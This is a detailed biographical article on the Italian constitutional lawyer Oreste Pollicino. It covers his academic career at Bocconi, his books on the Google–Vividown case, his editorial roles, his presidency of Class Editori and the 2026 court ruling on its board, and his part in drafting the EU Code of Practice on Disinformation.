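# Oreste Pollicino: career, publications and public roles of an Italian scholar of digital rights

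## Education, academic career and teaching at Bocconi

Oreste Pollicino (born 1975) is an Italian constitutional lawyer and a full professor at Bocconi University in Milan. He works on fundamental rights online, media law and the regulation of AI. *Oreste Pollicino*, his profile on Bocconi's website, lists him as professor of "Constitutional Law and AI regulation". He directs a master's programme in technology law, edits the journal MediaLaws and has held several Italian and European public appointments.

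Constitutional lawyers study the rules that set up a state's institutions, divide power among them and limit what they may do to people. Many of those limits are fundamental rights, such as free expression and privacy, that a constitution or the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. Traditionally, people hold these rights against the state. If a government bans a newspaper, its publisher can invoke free expression in court. On the traditional view, the constitution has little bearing on a video platform that deletes a clip, because the platform is a private company enforcing its terms of service. But a few companies now decide much of what people can publish and find, and they hold a great deal of personal data. Scholars of digital constitutionalism ask, for example, whether such companies owe their users something like what a state owes its citizens. They also ask who has infringed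 whose rights when a state makes platforms answer for what users upload and the platforms respond by deleting lawful speech. Pollicino came to these questions from a fairly traditional training in European law.

The fullest record of Pollicino's career is in three of his own CVs: a *Curriculum vitae* of about 2017 on the website of the Italian communications regulator AGCOM, another of about 2019 on the University of Palermo's website, and a *Curriculum Vitae et studiorum* from 2024. They list the same degrees and main Bocconi posts but differ on several smaller points.

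### Education and posts

Pollicino studied law at the University of Messina, in Sicily, from 1994 to 1999 and graduated with the highest mark. The thesis was on the protection of privacy in Italy and its implications in European law, at a time when Italy's first general data protection statute was only a few years old. Pollicino then took a master's degree in European law at Bologna, with a thesis on the difficulty of reconciling antitrust law with databases. (The degree is dated 2000 in the two earlier CVs and 2000–2001 in the 2024 one.) In 2001–2002 Pollicino took a Master of Laws (LL.M.) at the College of Europe in Bruges, with a thesis on how the EU's Court of Justice reasons when it applies the principle of equality.

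Pollicino continued to study equality in his doctorate at the University of Milan from 2002 to 2005, writing his thesis on sex discrimination and preferential treatment in European law. An example of preferential treatment is a rule that gives a promotion to the woman when a man and a woman are equally qualified. EU law forbids sex discrimination, so the Court of Justice had to decide whether such a rule breaks the ban or serves its purpose. The court rejected an automatic preference for women in *Kalanke* (1995), but in *Marschall* (1997) it accepted one that allowed exceptions. The thesis won the Marco Biagi prize and came out as a book in 2005.

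In a news item about a later appointment, Bocconi University also lists Oxford among the places where Pollicino was educated. Going by the CVs, his stays at Oxford were visiting fellowships and did not lead to a degree.

Pollicino began teaching at Bocconi in 2002, while working on his doctorate, with a course in Italian and comparative public law. He held a postdoctoral post on welfare in Europe from January 2005 to August 2007. In April 2006 he won a national competition for a professorship in comparative public law, and in September 2007 he became associate professor of comparative law. He became full professor of constitutional law in March 2016. SDA Bocconi, the university's business school, gives the same years for both promotions in its profile *Oreste Pollicino*.

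Between the two promotions Pollicino obtained the national scientific habilitation, which a scholar in Italy needs before a university can appoint them associate or full professor. Parliament created the habilitation in a 2010 reform. A national committee for each group of subjects judges candidates' publications and other qualifications. Successful candidates must still win a post at a university, so a gap like Pollicino's, from January 2014 to March 2016, is not unusual. Pollicino qualified as full professor in three subjects at once: constitutional law, comparative public law and EU law. In all three CVs he says he was "the only candidate nationally" to do so in three legal subjects, a claim for which the CVs are the only source.

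### From European courts to internet law

The three subjects fit what Pollicino had been publishing. A judge in an EU country may have to apply the national constitution, EU law as interpreted by the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, and the European Convention on Human Rights, which has its own court in Strasbourg. The highest courts of these systems do not always agree on which has final authority. Much therefore depends on whether they follow one another, resist or compromise.

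Pollicino's 2010 book, *Allargamento dell'Europa ad est e rapporti tra Corti costituzionali e Corti europee*, examined relations between constitutional courts and European courts in light of the EU's enlargement to the east, which brought in a group of states with their own constitutional courts. Its subtitle refers to a possible general theory of how supranational law affects national systems. Also in 2010, Pollicino and Giuseppe Martinico edited a comparative volume on how national judges treat supranational law. In 2012 they published *The Interaction between Europe's Legal Systems*, on "judicial dialogue", the lawyers' term for the way courts cite and answer one another's rulings.

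Pollicino's work on the internet overlapped with his work on European courts. He was teaching information and media law at Bocconi by 2005–2006 and internet law a year later, and his first book on an internet case appeared in the same year as the book on enlargement. He was still writing about European courts in 2014 and 2015, when several of his articles discussed judicial dialogue in internet cases or the passage "from atoms to bits" in the courts' reasoning. Others dealt with *Google Spain*, the 2014 ruling in which the Court of Justice let people ask search engines to remove certain links about them.

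The history of one monograph shows the change of emphasis quite well. In the CV of about 2017 Pollicino announced a book for that year, *Protection of Fundamental Rights in Internet and Judicial Interaction*. By about 2019 the expected date was 2020. What seems to be the same project came out with the same publisher, Hart, in 2021, and by then "judicial interaction" had gone from the title and the subtitle was *A Road Towards Digital Constitutionalism?*

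### The Google–Vividown case

Pollicino wrote two books about the internet case of 2010, a criminal trial in Milan. In September 2006 pupils at a school in Turin filmed themselves bullying a disabled classmate and uploaded the clip to Google Video, a video-sharing site that Google ran before it bought YouTube. The clip stayed up for nearly two months, and thousands of people saw it. The pupils mentioned Vivi Down, an association for people with Down's syndrome, in the clip, and the association complained to the police. Google removed the video in November at the request of the postal police, according to EDRi (2014), a European network of digital rights groups. Google also helped to identify the pupils, who received community service in separate proceedings.

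Vivi Down and the boy's father also wanted Google held responsible for the video, and prosecutors charged four Google executives with defamation and unlawful processing of personal data. None of the four had any part in making or posting the video.

Much of the case depended on whether Google Video was a hosting provider or a content provider. Under the EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000, a hosting provider, which only stores what its users upload, has no general duty to monitor that material. It is not liable for illegal material if it acts once it knows the material is illegal. *The Italian Google Verdict* (Moscon, 2010) describes both sides' arguments. The prosecutors argued that Google necessarily processed the data in every upload, which made it a content provider, responsible for the material. Google answered that it was only a host, that only the uploader had to obtain the boy's consent,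 and that it made no profit from a free service.

Profit mattered because Article 167 of the Italian Privacy Code, quoted in WILMap's *Corte di Cassazione [Supreme Court], Third Criminal Section, Google-Vividown, 5107/14*, punishes unlawful processing by someone who seeks a gain or means to cause harm, if harm results.

In 2010 the Court of Milan acquitted all four executives of defamation and convicted three of them of the data protection offence. According to Claims Journal (2010), the three were Google's chief legal officer, its global privacy counsel and a former board member of Google Italy. Each received a suspended sentence of six months. As Moscon reports, the judge accepted that nobody could check thousands of uploads for breaches of privacy and that the law does not require the impossible, and so did not say that Google should have screened the video. But the judge held that a provider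 must tell its users clearly what privacy law requires of them, and Google had put only a vague warning in section 9 of its general conditions, where few would find it. Because Google could connect advertising to the service, the judge also found that it aimed to profit, and concluded that the company had knowingly accepted the risk of spreading sensitive data.

WILMap, Stanford's database of rulings on internet intermediaries, has a different version, in which the trial court convicted for failure to prevent a crime. Moscon's account is much more detailed, and the conviction WILMap describes would be hard to reconcile with the judge's denial of any duty to check uploads in advance.

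The 2010 convictions of three Google executives worried the industry. Web companies feared that they would have to police their content in Italy and perhaps elsewhere, according to Associated Press' *Italian court overturns Google convictions* (2012). On 21 December 2012 the Milan Court of Appeal acquitted the three. It filed its reasons two months later, and Liguori and De Santis, two lawyers who analysed them for MediaLaws, took the main principle to be that internet providers have no general duty to monitor what users upload. According to LexBlog's *Court of Milan overturns 2010 convictions of Google executives over bullying video* (2013), the court reasoned that Google had not created the video, did not know of it before the complaint, and could not verify whether it contained unlawfully processed data. The court then read data protection law and e-commerce law together and found no duty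 to monitor in either. It also cited two recent Court of Justice rulings on filtering, *Sabam* and *Netlog*. A filter that cannot reliably tell lawful from unlawful material will block some lawful material, which threatens freedom of information.

The Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for criminal cases, upheld the acquittals on 17 December 2013. According to Matzneller's (2014) summary, *Supreme Appeal Court Finds Google Executives Not Liable for Violent Video*, the court treated Google Video as a hosting provider because it only provided storage and contributed nothing to the content. The person who uploaded the video was liable, and a host avoided liability as long as it deleted or blocked the material on learning of it. The judges described a host's duties once it knows of an infringement as a balance between the provider's freedom and the protection of people whose rights may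 have been breached.

The case involved constitutional law because the courts had to weigh fundamental rights to decide what a private company must do, even though no state agency had censored or exposed anyone. The boy had a right to privacy and dignity. Users had a right to publish and receive information, which a duty to filter would have put at risk, and the company had its own freedom to do business.

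Pollicino's first book on the case, written with Guido Camera, was *La legge è uguale, anche sul web* ("The law is equal, on the web too"). It came out in 2010, the year of the convictions, and its subtitle describes it as a look behind the scenes. His second, *Modeling the Liability of Internet Service Providers* (2013), written with Ernesto Apa and subtitled "a constitutional perspective", discusses the case as part of a wider study of legal models for the liability of internet providers. It could not cover the Court of Cassation's reasons, which the court filed only in February 2014. Pollicino returned to what he called the Google v. Vividown "saga" in a long yearbook chapter on its European and constitutional implications.

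### Teaching and the LL.M.

In his first years at Bocconi, Pollicino taught public law and, in a master's programme, regulation and competition law. He later taught information and media law, internet law and, around 2010, constitutional adjudication and regional law. His 2024 CV also lists courses on cybersecurity, robotics and AI, mergers in the digital sector, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

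Much of this newer teaching belongs to a one-year LL.M. in English, originally called the LL.M. in Law of Internet Technology. Its fifth edition began in September 2021, according to Ripamonti's Bocconi news article *Master the Law of the Future*. If the programme has run every year, the first edition began in 2017, which fits Pollicino's 2024 CV, where he records teaching on it from 2017 to 2019 and directing it from 2020. Marco Bassini, then its coordinator, told Ripamonti that Bocconi had chosen English because digital law is usually supranational. About 30 to 40% of the students in the fourth edition came from abroad.

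Bocconi renamed its LLM in Law of Internet Technology after the edition that graduated in November 2024, calling it Law of Technology and Automated Systems (LATAS). Pollicino said at the graduation ceremony that the name was changed because AI, robotics and other emerging fields increasingly shape the intersection of technology and law (Bozzi and Crepaldi, 2024, *Graduation Ceremony of Bocconi's LLM in Law of Internet Technology*). Bocconi University's older page, *LL.M. in Law of Internet Technology*, listed intellectual property and competition rules as examples of what students would learn. Its current page, *LLM in Law of Technology and Automated Systems*, lists privacy, AI, blockchain and cybersecurity first, but still includes intellectual property and e-commerce.

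The full-time edition that began in September 2026 has seven months of compulsory and elective courses, followed by two to three months for an internship or final project. It carries 60 university credits. A part-time version takes two years. Students can also apply for a dual programme with King's College London, in which they spend one semester in each city and earn two degrees. Pollicino now shares the directorship with Francesco Paolo Patti, who runs the London track. The teachers come from law firms and public bodies as well as universities; Bocconi University's *Faculty* page lists a director from the European Commission and Ernesto Apa, the co-author of the 2013 book.

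Pollicino's title has moved in the same direction. His CV of about 2017 lists him as professor of constitutional law, and those of about 2019 and 2024 as professor of constitutional law and media law. His Bocconi profile, *Oreste Pollicino*, still listed courses in GDPR, media law and internet law for 2023/24. By the 2025/26 version, "AI regulation" had replaced media law in both his title and the list of courses. Trieste Next's speaker page for a September 2026 festival, also titled *Oreste Pollicino*, has "AI Law" instead. Because the second half of the title varies so much, it is probably best read as a description of what he teaches and writes about. His professorship of constitutional law has not changed since 2016.

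### Visiting posts and legal practice

Pollicino was a visiting scholar at the Central European University in Budapest in 2005 and 2009, and a visiting fellow at Oxford's Institute of European and Comparative Law in 2011 and 2013. He went back to Oxford in early 2014 as Jemolo Fellow at Nuffield College. In 2023–2024 he held a senior Emile Noël fellowship at New York University, with Fulbright support.

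Pollicino taught a course on law and cinema at Haifa, and later one on digital rights, but his CVs differ on the dates of his visits. The CV from about 2017 lists only one visit, in July 2015. The one from about 2019 lists visits in 2015, 2016 and 2018, and the 2024 CV omits the 2015 visit. *Oreste Pollicino*, his author page at the Italian business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, lists him as a visiting professor at Singapore's national university, but his CVs describe the Singapore teaching as an eight-hour course in Bocconi's own campus-abroad programme.

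Pollicino has also practised law alongside his university posts, and MediaLaws' *Oreste Pollicino* profile describes him as a barrister before the Court of Cassation. For about a decade he was of counsel, a senior lawyer attached to a firm without being a partner, at Portolano Cavallo, which has a strong media practice. His 2024 CV dates this role from 2010 to 2019, but his CV from about 2017 gives 2008 as the starting year. Either way, he held the position when the 2013 book on Google–Vividown was published, and his co-author, Apa, is now at the same firm. From 2021 to 2023 Pollicino was a partner in DigitalMediaLaws, a law firm he co-founded. He later founded Pollicino AIdvisory, according to AI Week's *Oreste Pollicino*, a 2026 conference speaker page.

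## Journals, blogs and other publishing roles

Pollicino helps to run two publishing ventures, MediaLaws and Diritti Comparati ("comparative rights"), each with a blog for quick commentary and a scholarly journal. His 2024 CV lists all four publications under the heading "founder and editor in chief", which makes them look more like one person's work than they are. The International Institute of Communications' profile *Oreste Pollicino (Prof)* describes him as the founder and executive director of the MediaLaws site and its journal, but as only one of several founders and directors of the Diritti Comparati journal.

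### MediaLaws

The MediaLaws blog, which is older than the journal, covers media law and policy from a comparative perspective. Its articles include Liguori and De Santis's analysis of the Google–Vividown appeal ruling.

The journal, *Rivista di diritto dei media* ("media law review"), followed in 2017 as a free online publication with three issues a year. Pollicino was one of its four founders, with Giulio Enea Vigevani, Carlo Melzi d'Eril and Marco Bassini. All four also helped write a 2019 textbook on information and media law. The first issue of the journal included an article by Bassini and Vigevani on fake news, then a new subject for Italian constitutional lawyers. Referees assess the journal's articles without knowing who wrote them.

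On the MediaLaws site, Pollicino's profile gives his current role as editor-in-chief.

### Diritti Comparati

The Diritti Comparati blog is subtitled "Comparare i diritti fondamentali in Europa" ("Comparing fundamental rights in Europe"). Its journal, *Rivista di Diritti Comparati*, dates from 2017, comes out three times a year and uses anonymous referees.

The two ventures have the same form but differ in subject. MediaLaws covers the law on the press, broadcasting, platforms and personal data. Diritti Comparati is open to any fundamental right, from asylum to equal pay, as long as the author compares legal systems or looks at how they affect one another. Some rulings fit both. An article on *Google Spain* could go to MediaLaws if it covered what a search engine must now remove, and to Diritti Comparati if it covered how national courts received the judgment. The division matches quite closely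 the two subjects of Pollicino's own research, the internet and European courts.

### Why run a blog beside a journal?

The obvious reason for a blog is speed. When a court issues an important judgment, lawyers and officials want to know within days what it changes, which is too soon for a journal that waits for referees and publishes every four months. A blog can publish an analysis in time, and its author can still develop the argument into an article later.

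The journal offers academic credit, which a blog cannot. In law, candidates for Italy's national scientific habilitation are assessed partly on how many articles they have published in "class A" journals. The national evaluation agency, ANVUR, keeps the list of these journals, which must have peer review. A blog post may reach far more readers than an article, but it does not add to this count. A scholar who wants to comment on current cases and also give younger colleagues somewhere useful to publish therefore has a reason to run both a blog and a journal.

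In Pollicino's 2024 CV, peer-reviewed articles and chapters fill about twelve pages, newspaper pieces about six and blog entries about two. The newspaper pieces have often been about AI in recent years.

### Other editorial work

According to his CV, Pollicino also directs two book series: *Law and Policy of the New Media*, with the Rome publisher Aracne, and *Verba Libera 4.0*, with Filodiritto in Bologna.

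The CV lists a third journal, the *International Journal of Communications Law and Policy*, under the same "founder and editor in chief" heading. Pollicino is very unlikely to have founded it, because it dates from the late 1990s, when he was an undergraduate in Messina. The heading probably means that he founded some of the listed publications and edits or has edited others.

A separate list in the CV names twenty law reviews, though Pollicino marks two of them as journals for which he only referees. The best known is the *American Journal of Comparative Law*, where he lists himself on the board of editors. "Metaphors, Judicial Frames and Fundamental Rights in Cyberspace", which he wrote with A. Morelli, appeared there in 2020 and won a 2021 prize from the American Society of Comparative Law. He is also case note editor of the *Global Privacy Law Review*. Most of the other reviews are Italian.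 The list doesn't show how much work each position involves, which varies a lot between editorial boards.

### The presidency of Class Editori

Pollicino has also been president of Class Editori, a listed publishing company, since November 2025. The company publishes the financial daily *MF-Milano Finanza* and the magazine *Gentleman*, and controls the business channel Class CNBC and the food and wine group Gambero Rosso. It reported revenues of €80.4 million and a net loss of €5.8 million for 2025 in its April 2026 results statement, *Il Cda approva il progetto di bilancio e il consolidato 2025*.

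According to the same statement, the board named Pollicino president on 14 November 2025 in place of Giorgio Luigi Guatri, who had resigned. (The company's English-language page, Class Editori's *Boards*, still had Guatri as president in mid-2026 and left Pollicino out. It is simply out of date.)

Pollicino joined the board of Class Editori by co-option, which means that the remaining directors filled the empty seat themselves. Under Italian law a co-opted director serves only until the next shareholders' meeting, so the shareholders had to vote on his appointment. Teleborsa's *Class Editori, assemblea approva bilancio e autorizzazione acquisto azioni proprie* (2026) reported that on 25 June 2026 they appointed Pollicino and another co-opted director, Diletta Livi, until the approval of the accounts for 2027, with the same pay as their predecessors.

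The presidency appears to be non-executive. Another director, Daniele Lucherini, handles ordinary management, and in April 2026 the board confirmed Pollicino as one of five independent directors. In company law, a director's independence depends on their ties to the company and to those who control it.

One question is whether the presidency could influence what Pollicino writes and edits, because Class Editori has a direct interest in the rules on media and AI. In September 2025, about seven weeks before he arrived, it launched MF GPT, a chatbot that answers questions from the group's news and archive and gives a source for each paragraph. In 2025 the group's operating profit before depreciation, as defined in its agreement with its banks, was €5.5 million, below the required minimum of €9.8 million. Class Editori attributed the shortfall mainly to the resources spent on MF GPT. Readers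 of an article by Pollicino on AI and news publishing would want to know about this connection, and his MediaLaws profile discloses the presidency.

### The Milan court's ruling

On 26 November 2026, Italian newspapers reported that the Court of Milan had annulled the shareholder resolutions of 26 June 2025 that elected Class Editori's board and its statutory auditors, the internal body that supervises an Italian company's directors. The claimant was VM 2006, which holds 8.3% of the shares and is linked to the businessman Francesco Gaetano Caltagirone, according to Barbera's *Class Editori, il tribunale annulla le nomine di cda e collegio sindacale* (2026).

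Shareholders of an Italian listed company vote for competing lists of candidates, and the law reserves some seats for a minority list. That list must not be linked to the controlling shareholder, who could otherwise arrange it and defeat the purpose of the rule. At the June 2025 meeting, the list of Paolo Panerai, who runs the company, won 59% of the votes. The list of the shareholder Rome Communication came second with about 31%, which gave it one director and the chair of the auditors. VM 2006, which elected nobody, argued that the two winning lists were connected.

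The court agreed. It looked at personal, professional and business ties between the promoters and candidates of the two lists, including Rome Communication's dealings with Netclasspi, a company part-owned by Class. Dagospia's *La “class” non è acqua* (2026) reported that VM 2006 did not have to prove that the second list was a decoy, because the court judged the connection on the facts as a whole. il Giornale's *Class Editori, annullate le nomine di cda e collegio sindacale* (2026) quotes some of the reasoning. The judges accepted that independence of mind is a personal virtue, and that even a relative or friend of the controlling shareholder may have it. But they held that the law has to protect independence with formal tools, such as the ban on linked lists. In their view, minority directors should not have to worry about whether the controlling shareholders will nominate them again.

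None of this concerns Pollicino's conduct, and he was not elected at that meeting. It is unclear whether the ruling affects his position. According to Dagospia, the court also annulled resolutions "strictly connected" to the 2025 election or resulting from it, but no published report says whether these include his appointment.

Pollicino's seat as a director seems more secure than his presidency. The directors who co-opted him and made him president owed their own seats to the annulled vote, and he took over a seat on that same board. But his directorship now rests on a separate resolution, which shareholders passed at a different meeting in June 2026. His presidency reportedly comes from the board's decision of November 2025.

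Even if Pollicino's seat is safe, the ruling could cut his term short. Under the civil code, a director who fills a vacancy serves only as long as the rest of the board. If most of the shareholder-elected directors lose their seats, those who remain must call a meeting to replace them. Il Giornale described the make-up of the company's boards as an open question.

Class Editori says it will appeal the decision, which it called "erronea e ingiusta" (mistaken and unjust), according to Dagospia's *Uno scazzo di gran “class”* (30 November 2026). No filing had been reported by early December. The timing may matter to everyone on the board, because Italian courts have often held that a judgment that undoes a legal act, rather than ordering someone to pay, takes effect only once it is final.

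## The EU disinformation code and other public appointments

Pollicino's best-documented public work concerns the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation, a set of commitments that platforms and other bodies sign voluntarily. He was among the critics of the first version in 2018 and coordinated the drafting of the second in 2022.

Most disinformation is legal, which makes it hard to regulate. A state can order a website to take down a threat or a fraudulent advertisement, but a general ban on false statements would require officials to decide what is true. The European Commission, the EU's executive, therefore began by asking companies to act voluntarily.

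### The expert group and the 2018 code

In January 2018 the Commission appointed 39 experts to advise it on fake news, according to its notice *Experts appointed to the High-Level Group on Fake News and online disinformation* (2018). It had received 349 applications. Facebook, Google and the broadcaster Mediaset had seats as organisations, while Pollicino sat in a personal capacity. EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Fake News (HLEG-FN)*, a copy of the official register entry, lists him in the subgroup on the legal framework and fundamental principles.

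At the first meeting, that subgroup wanted to drop the narrow term "fake news" and look at disinformation more widely, meaning legal material spread on purpose to deceive the public. Another subgroup doubted that self-regulation would work, given the experience with advertising. The European Commission's *Minutes of the First Meeting of the High-Level Expert Group* (2018) do not attribute these views to individuals, and members had to sign a confidentiality clause, so Pollicino's contribution is unknown.

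The group reported in March 2018. It advised against censorship and proposed ten principles for a code that the platforms would write themselves. In May the Commission set up a forum to produce the code. Its Working Group of platforms and advertisers drafted the text, while its Sounding Board of media organisations, civil society groups, fact-checkers and academics, including Pollicino, could only advise.

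The resulting code contained 15 commitments, on issues such as fake accounts and the labelling of political advertising. In *Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2018), the Commission said this was the first time anywhere that an industry had voluntarily agreed on standards against disinformation.

In *The Sounding Board's Unanimous Final Opinion on the So-Called Code of Practice* (2018), the board argued that the EU disinformation code was hardly a code, because it had no common approach, clear commitments, measurable objectives or means of enforcement. The EU defines self-regulation as a system in which the participants adopt common guidelines and are responsible for monitoring and enforcing them. The board concluded that the platforms had not delivered self-regulation, since nobody could monitor or enforce the text. Its *Joint Press Statement* (2018) named 13 members, including Pollicino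 and seven representatives of publishers, broadcasters or journalists.

The Working Group replied that the expert group had itself recommended starting with a non-regulatory approach. Its spokesperson, Siada El Ramly, said in a statement published by AIM, a trade association for consumer brands, that the drafters had worked with "genuine commitment". This answers the charge of bad faith but not the complaint that nobody could measure the platforms' promises.

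By 2020 the Commission had accepted part of this criticism. According to its later summary, its assessment praised the code as a framework for cooperation but found that platforms applied it incompletely and differently across EU countries. In *Sounding Board Members React to EC Communication on Disinformation* (June 2020), Pollicino and six other board members called for access to platforms' data, strong performance indicators, regular talks that included regulators, and "a meaningful sanctions regime". They also wanted co-regulation, in which companies still write detailed commitments but public authorities set the aims and oversee the results.

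### Negotiating the 2022 code

The Commission published guidance in May 2021 on what a stronger code should contain, and the revision began the next month. The original signatories and a wide range of newcomers took part. Those who eventually signed included Meta, Google, Twitter, TikTok and Microsoft, along with smaller platforms, advertising companies, fact-checkers and civil society groups.

Pollicino coordinated the drafting of the new code as "honest broker", a diplomatic term for a go-between whom all sides can trust to be neutral. The Commission used the term in its press release, *Disinformation* (2022), without explaining how neutrality would be judged. Pollicino told Costa (2022), in the Bocconi news item *A New Code of Discipline Against Online Disinformation*, that he had been a "facilitator and coordinator" of a very complex drafting process.

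According to Pollicino's 2024 CV, the Commission appointed him to the role in 2021. According to the Commission's press release, the signatories contracted him and the consultancy Valdani, Vicari and Associates (VVA) to facilitate the work. VVA had assessed the 2018 code in a study published in May 2020. Both accounts may be true if the Commission chose or approved Pollicino and the signatories then hired him, but the press release is the better source for the contract.

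Pollicino had publicly called for co-regulation and sanctions the year before he took the job. He could hold these views and still be neutral between the parties, and the Commission's guidance already pointed towards co-regulation. Although he coordinated the work on the code, the Commission describes it as the signatories' own, and no published account traces a particular clause to him.

By his own account, Pollicino began work on the code in autumn 2021. He handed the finished text to Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, on 16 June 2022. (His New York University profile says July, which must be a mistake.) The code had 34 signatories that day, and others have joined since. It contains 44 commitments and 128 specific measures, according to the Commission's policy page. Signatories choose which of them to accept.

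### How one commitment works

Suppose a video platform shows a car maker's advertisement beside a clip promoting a fake cancer cure. The car maker has unknowingly helped pay for the clip, and the platform has earned money from it.

The 2018 code required companies to give advertisers a way to monitor where their advertisements appeared. According to Brookings, an American think tank, Measure 1.1 of the 2022 code goes further by requiring the companies to check the placement themselves and keep advertising away from disinformation. Under Measure 1.2, they also tighten the conditions for sharing advertising revenue, so the maker of the clip may lose their income from it.

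A platform that accepts Measure 1.1 must describe its policy and report figures for what it did, such as the number of pages or websites on which it restricted advertising. Very large platforms report every six months and other signatories once a year. The reports are public, so researchers can, in principle, compare what a platform promised with its figures. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which assesses news sites for advertisers and also reports under the code, found gaps and asked all signatories that provide advertising technology to break down by country the pages and domains they had acted on.

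The code itself sets no fine for a platform that does nothing. Any penalty has to come from the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on the duties of online platforms and other intermediaries. The Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce certain risks, including risks to elections and public debate. Following a recognised code can help such a platform show that it is reducing those risks, and breaking the code can count against it. The platform can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, but only if it has broken the Act itself.

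Pollicino has sometimes put this more strongly, writing in *In the Regulatory Race, the EU Is Beating the US* (2023) that if signatories fail to keep their commitments, "there will be sanctions from EU institutions". That is too simple, because a small advertising firm that ignores its commitments faces embarrassment at most. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, had warned of fines for very large platforms that both repeatedly break the code and fail to reduce risks properly.

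### Pollicino's "third way"

When the code was new, Pollicino published an article in the *Rivista Trimestrale di Diritto Pubblico* on whether there is really a third way for digital regulation, between self-regulation and hard law. His *Asimmetrie valoriali transatlantiche tra self-regulation, hard law e co-regolazione* (2023) covers the same subject. Much of it seems to come from the earlier article, since it refers to other papers in the same symposium and describes the Digital Services Act as still awaiting the Council's vote.

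Pollicino starts from a constitutional difference between the United States, where free speech usually prevails over competing interests, and Europe, where it is one right among several. The European Convention on Human Rights lists grounds for restricting speech and forbids people to use their rights to destroy the rights of others. European law also gives more weight to the audience's interest in receiving information that is at least verifiable.

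He then argues that the 2018 code rested on an American metaphor. In a 1919 dissent, the Supreme Court justice Oliver Wendell Holmes defended free trade in ideas, on the view that truth does best in open competition. The court applied this idea to the internet in 1997. If the market corrects itself, the authorities can leave disinformation to the platforms. Pollicino says that this was the prevailing opinion in 2018 and that he opposed it. He objects partly on grounds of values and partly to the comparison itself. Holmes and the judges of 1997 could point to something like a free market, but by 2018 a few companies dominated the web, so a metaphor drawn from competition made little sense.

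This is a good argument against relying on the metaphor. It is less convincing as history, because Pollicino cites no Commission document with this reasoning, and his article contains a simpler explanation. He notes that the EU often turns to codes because it lacks the legal power to legislate or because some member states resist.

For a code of conduct to deserve the name, Pollicino sets four conditions:

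- clear objectives
- at least one measure for achieving each objective
- indicators that show whether the measures work
- a way to admit new signatories and keep checking the results

The 2018 code failed mainly on the indicators. Pollicino thinks the 2022 code does much better, and that the Digital Services Act turns it into a first experiment in co-regulation. His main evidence is a passage in the Act's preamble. Under it, if a platform refuses the Commission's invitation to take part in a code and does not properly explain why, the Commission may consider this when deciding whether the platform has broken the law. He sees this as close to a threat of outside enforcement, and accepts that it fits awkwardly with the Act's emphasis on codes being voluntary.

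Twitter, by then owned by Elon Musk, left the EU disinformation code in May 2023. Thierry Breton replied that the Digital Services Act would bind the company anyway. He was partly right. In December 2025 the Commission fined the company, now called X, €120 million under the Act. It fined X for misleading blue checkmarks, a poor archive of advertisements and obstructing researchers' access to data, not for leaving the code.

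On 13 February 2025 the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, made up of the national regulators, endorsed the code as a formal code of conduct under the Act. Since July 2025 independent auditors have had to check whether very large platforms keep the commitments they signed. Pollicino had predicted this, and it gives the third way more substance than it had in 2022.

It also gave platforms a reason to commit to less. In January 2025, a few weeks before the endorsement, Google told the Commission that it would withdraw from the code's fact-checking commitments. Companies that can choose their commitments can drop the ones they expect to fail, and the prospect of an audit gives them more reason to do so. So the third way exists, but it seems to work best for promises that platforms are already willing to make. For the rest, the Commission has to rely on the Act. The European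 technology policy think tank interface likewise finds that the line between voluntary cooperation and enforceable obligation remains unclear.

Some of the criticism was about the negotiation itself. EU DisinfoLab (2022), a Brussels organisation that investigates disinformation, welcomed the new code but said, as several civil society groups had, that the process should have engaged outside experts better. Pollicino's article is not a direct reply, but it describes the negotiation more favourably. He writes that the variety of signatories led to debate that was often harsh but very healthy. Both accounts can be true, because experts who were not going to sign had no natural place in a negotiation among signatories. A group of civil society and fact-checking organisations that did sign was also cautious. They said in Avaaz's *EU Disinformation Code* (2022) that platforms' performance could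 be judged only from January 2023, when the first reports were due.

### Seats on governing boards

Most of Pollicino's other public posts have been advisory. The main exception is his seat on the management board of the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights in Vienna, which he held from 2020 to 2025 according to his Bocconi profile. The board appoints the agency's director and adopts its budget and work programme. Each member state appoints one independent person for a single five-year term. Pollicino writes that he "represented Italy", but his CV more accurately calls him an independent member appointed by Italy, since members are not supposed to take instructions from their governments. He was also on the smaller executive board, which prepares the main board's decisions.

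The agency mostly collects evidence and gives advice. It might survey discrimination across the EU or publish an opinion on a draft law, but it cannot hear an individual's complaint or strike down a law. Pollicino could therefore vote on what the agency studied and how it spent its money, but not on what the EU did with the findings.

According to his CV and profile, since 2021 he has also sat on the board of the Digital Library, the Italian culture ministry's institute for digitising cultural heritage.

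### International advisory posts

Pollicino's profile lists two committees of the Council of Europe, the 46-country organisation that drew up the European Convention on Human Rights and is separate from the EU. The first, the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence, examined from 2019 to 2021 whether an AI treaty was feasible and what it might contain. A successor committee negotiated the treaty, which opened for signature in 2024. Pollicino calls himself a member of the first committee in one profile and a "participant" in another. The difference could matter, because the committee included many observers and other participants as well as government representatives. He says he is now Italy's expert on the steering committee for human rights, which drafts texts for member governments to adopt.

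According to his CV, Italy appointed him as an independent expert to the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. The partnership brings governments and specialists together for research and practical projects on AI, but has no power to regulate. It has been integrated with the OECD since 2024.

He was also an academic member of the plenary for the general-purpose AI code of practice, which the EU published in July 2025. The code helps developers of general-purpose models show that they comply with the AI Act, the 2024 EU regulation that sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. Like the disinformation code, it is voluntary but tied to a binding law. Pollicino had a much smaller role in this code. Independent chairs wrote the drafts, and the plenary, which had nearly a thousand participants, commented on them.

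### Advising Italian authorities

According to his CV, Pollicino has worked on four assignments as an outside expert for the communications regulator AGCOM, which takes binding decisions. In 2013 he advised on its regulation on online copyright, under which AGCOM can order providers to remove or block infringing material without a court judgment. He worked on a white paper on television in 2014 and another on the protection of digital content in 2016. Since 2021 he has worked on a fact-finding inquiry into digital platforms.

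According to the CV, he also sat on a 2018 justice ministry commission on applying the GDPR in Italy. The GDPR applies directly in every EU country, but each country had to amend or repeal conflicting older rules and fill in the points the regulation left open. Italy did so in August 2018 with a decree that rewrote much of its Privacy Code, including Article 167, which contains the offence at issue in the Google–Vividown trial. The commission's role was to prepare proposals, and the government adopted the decree.

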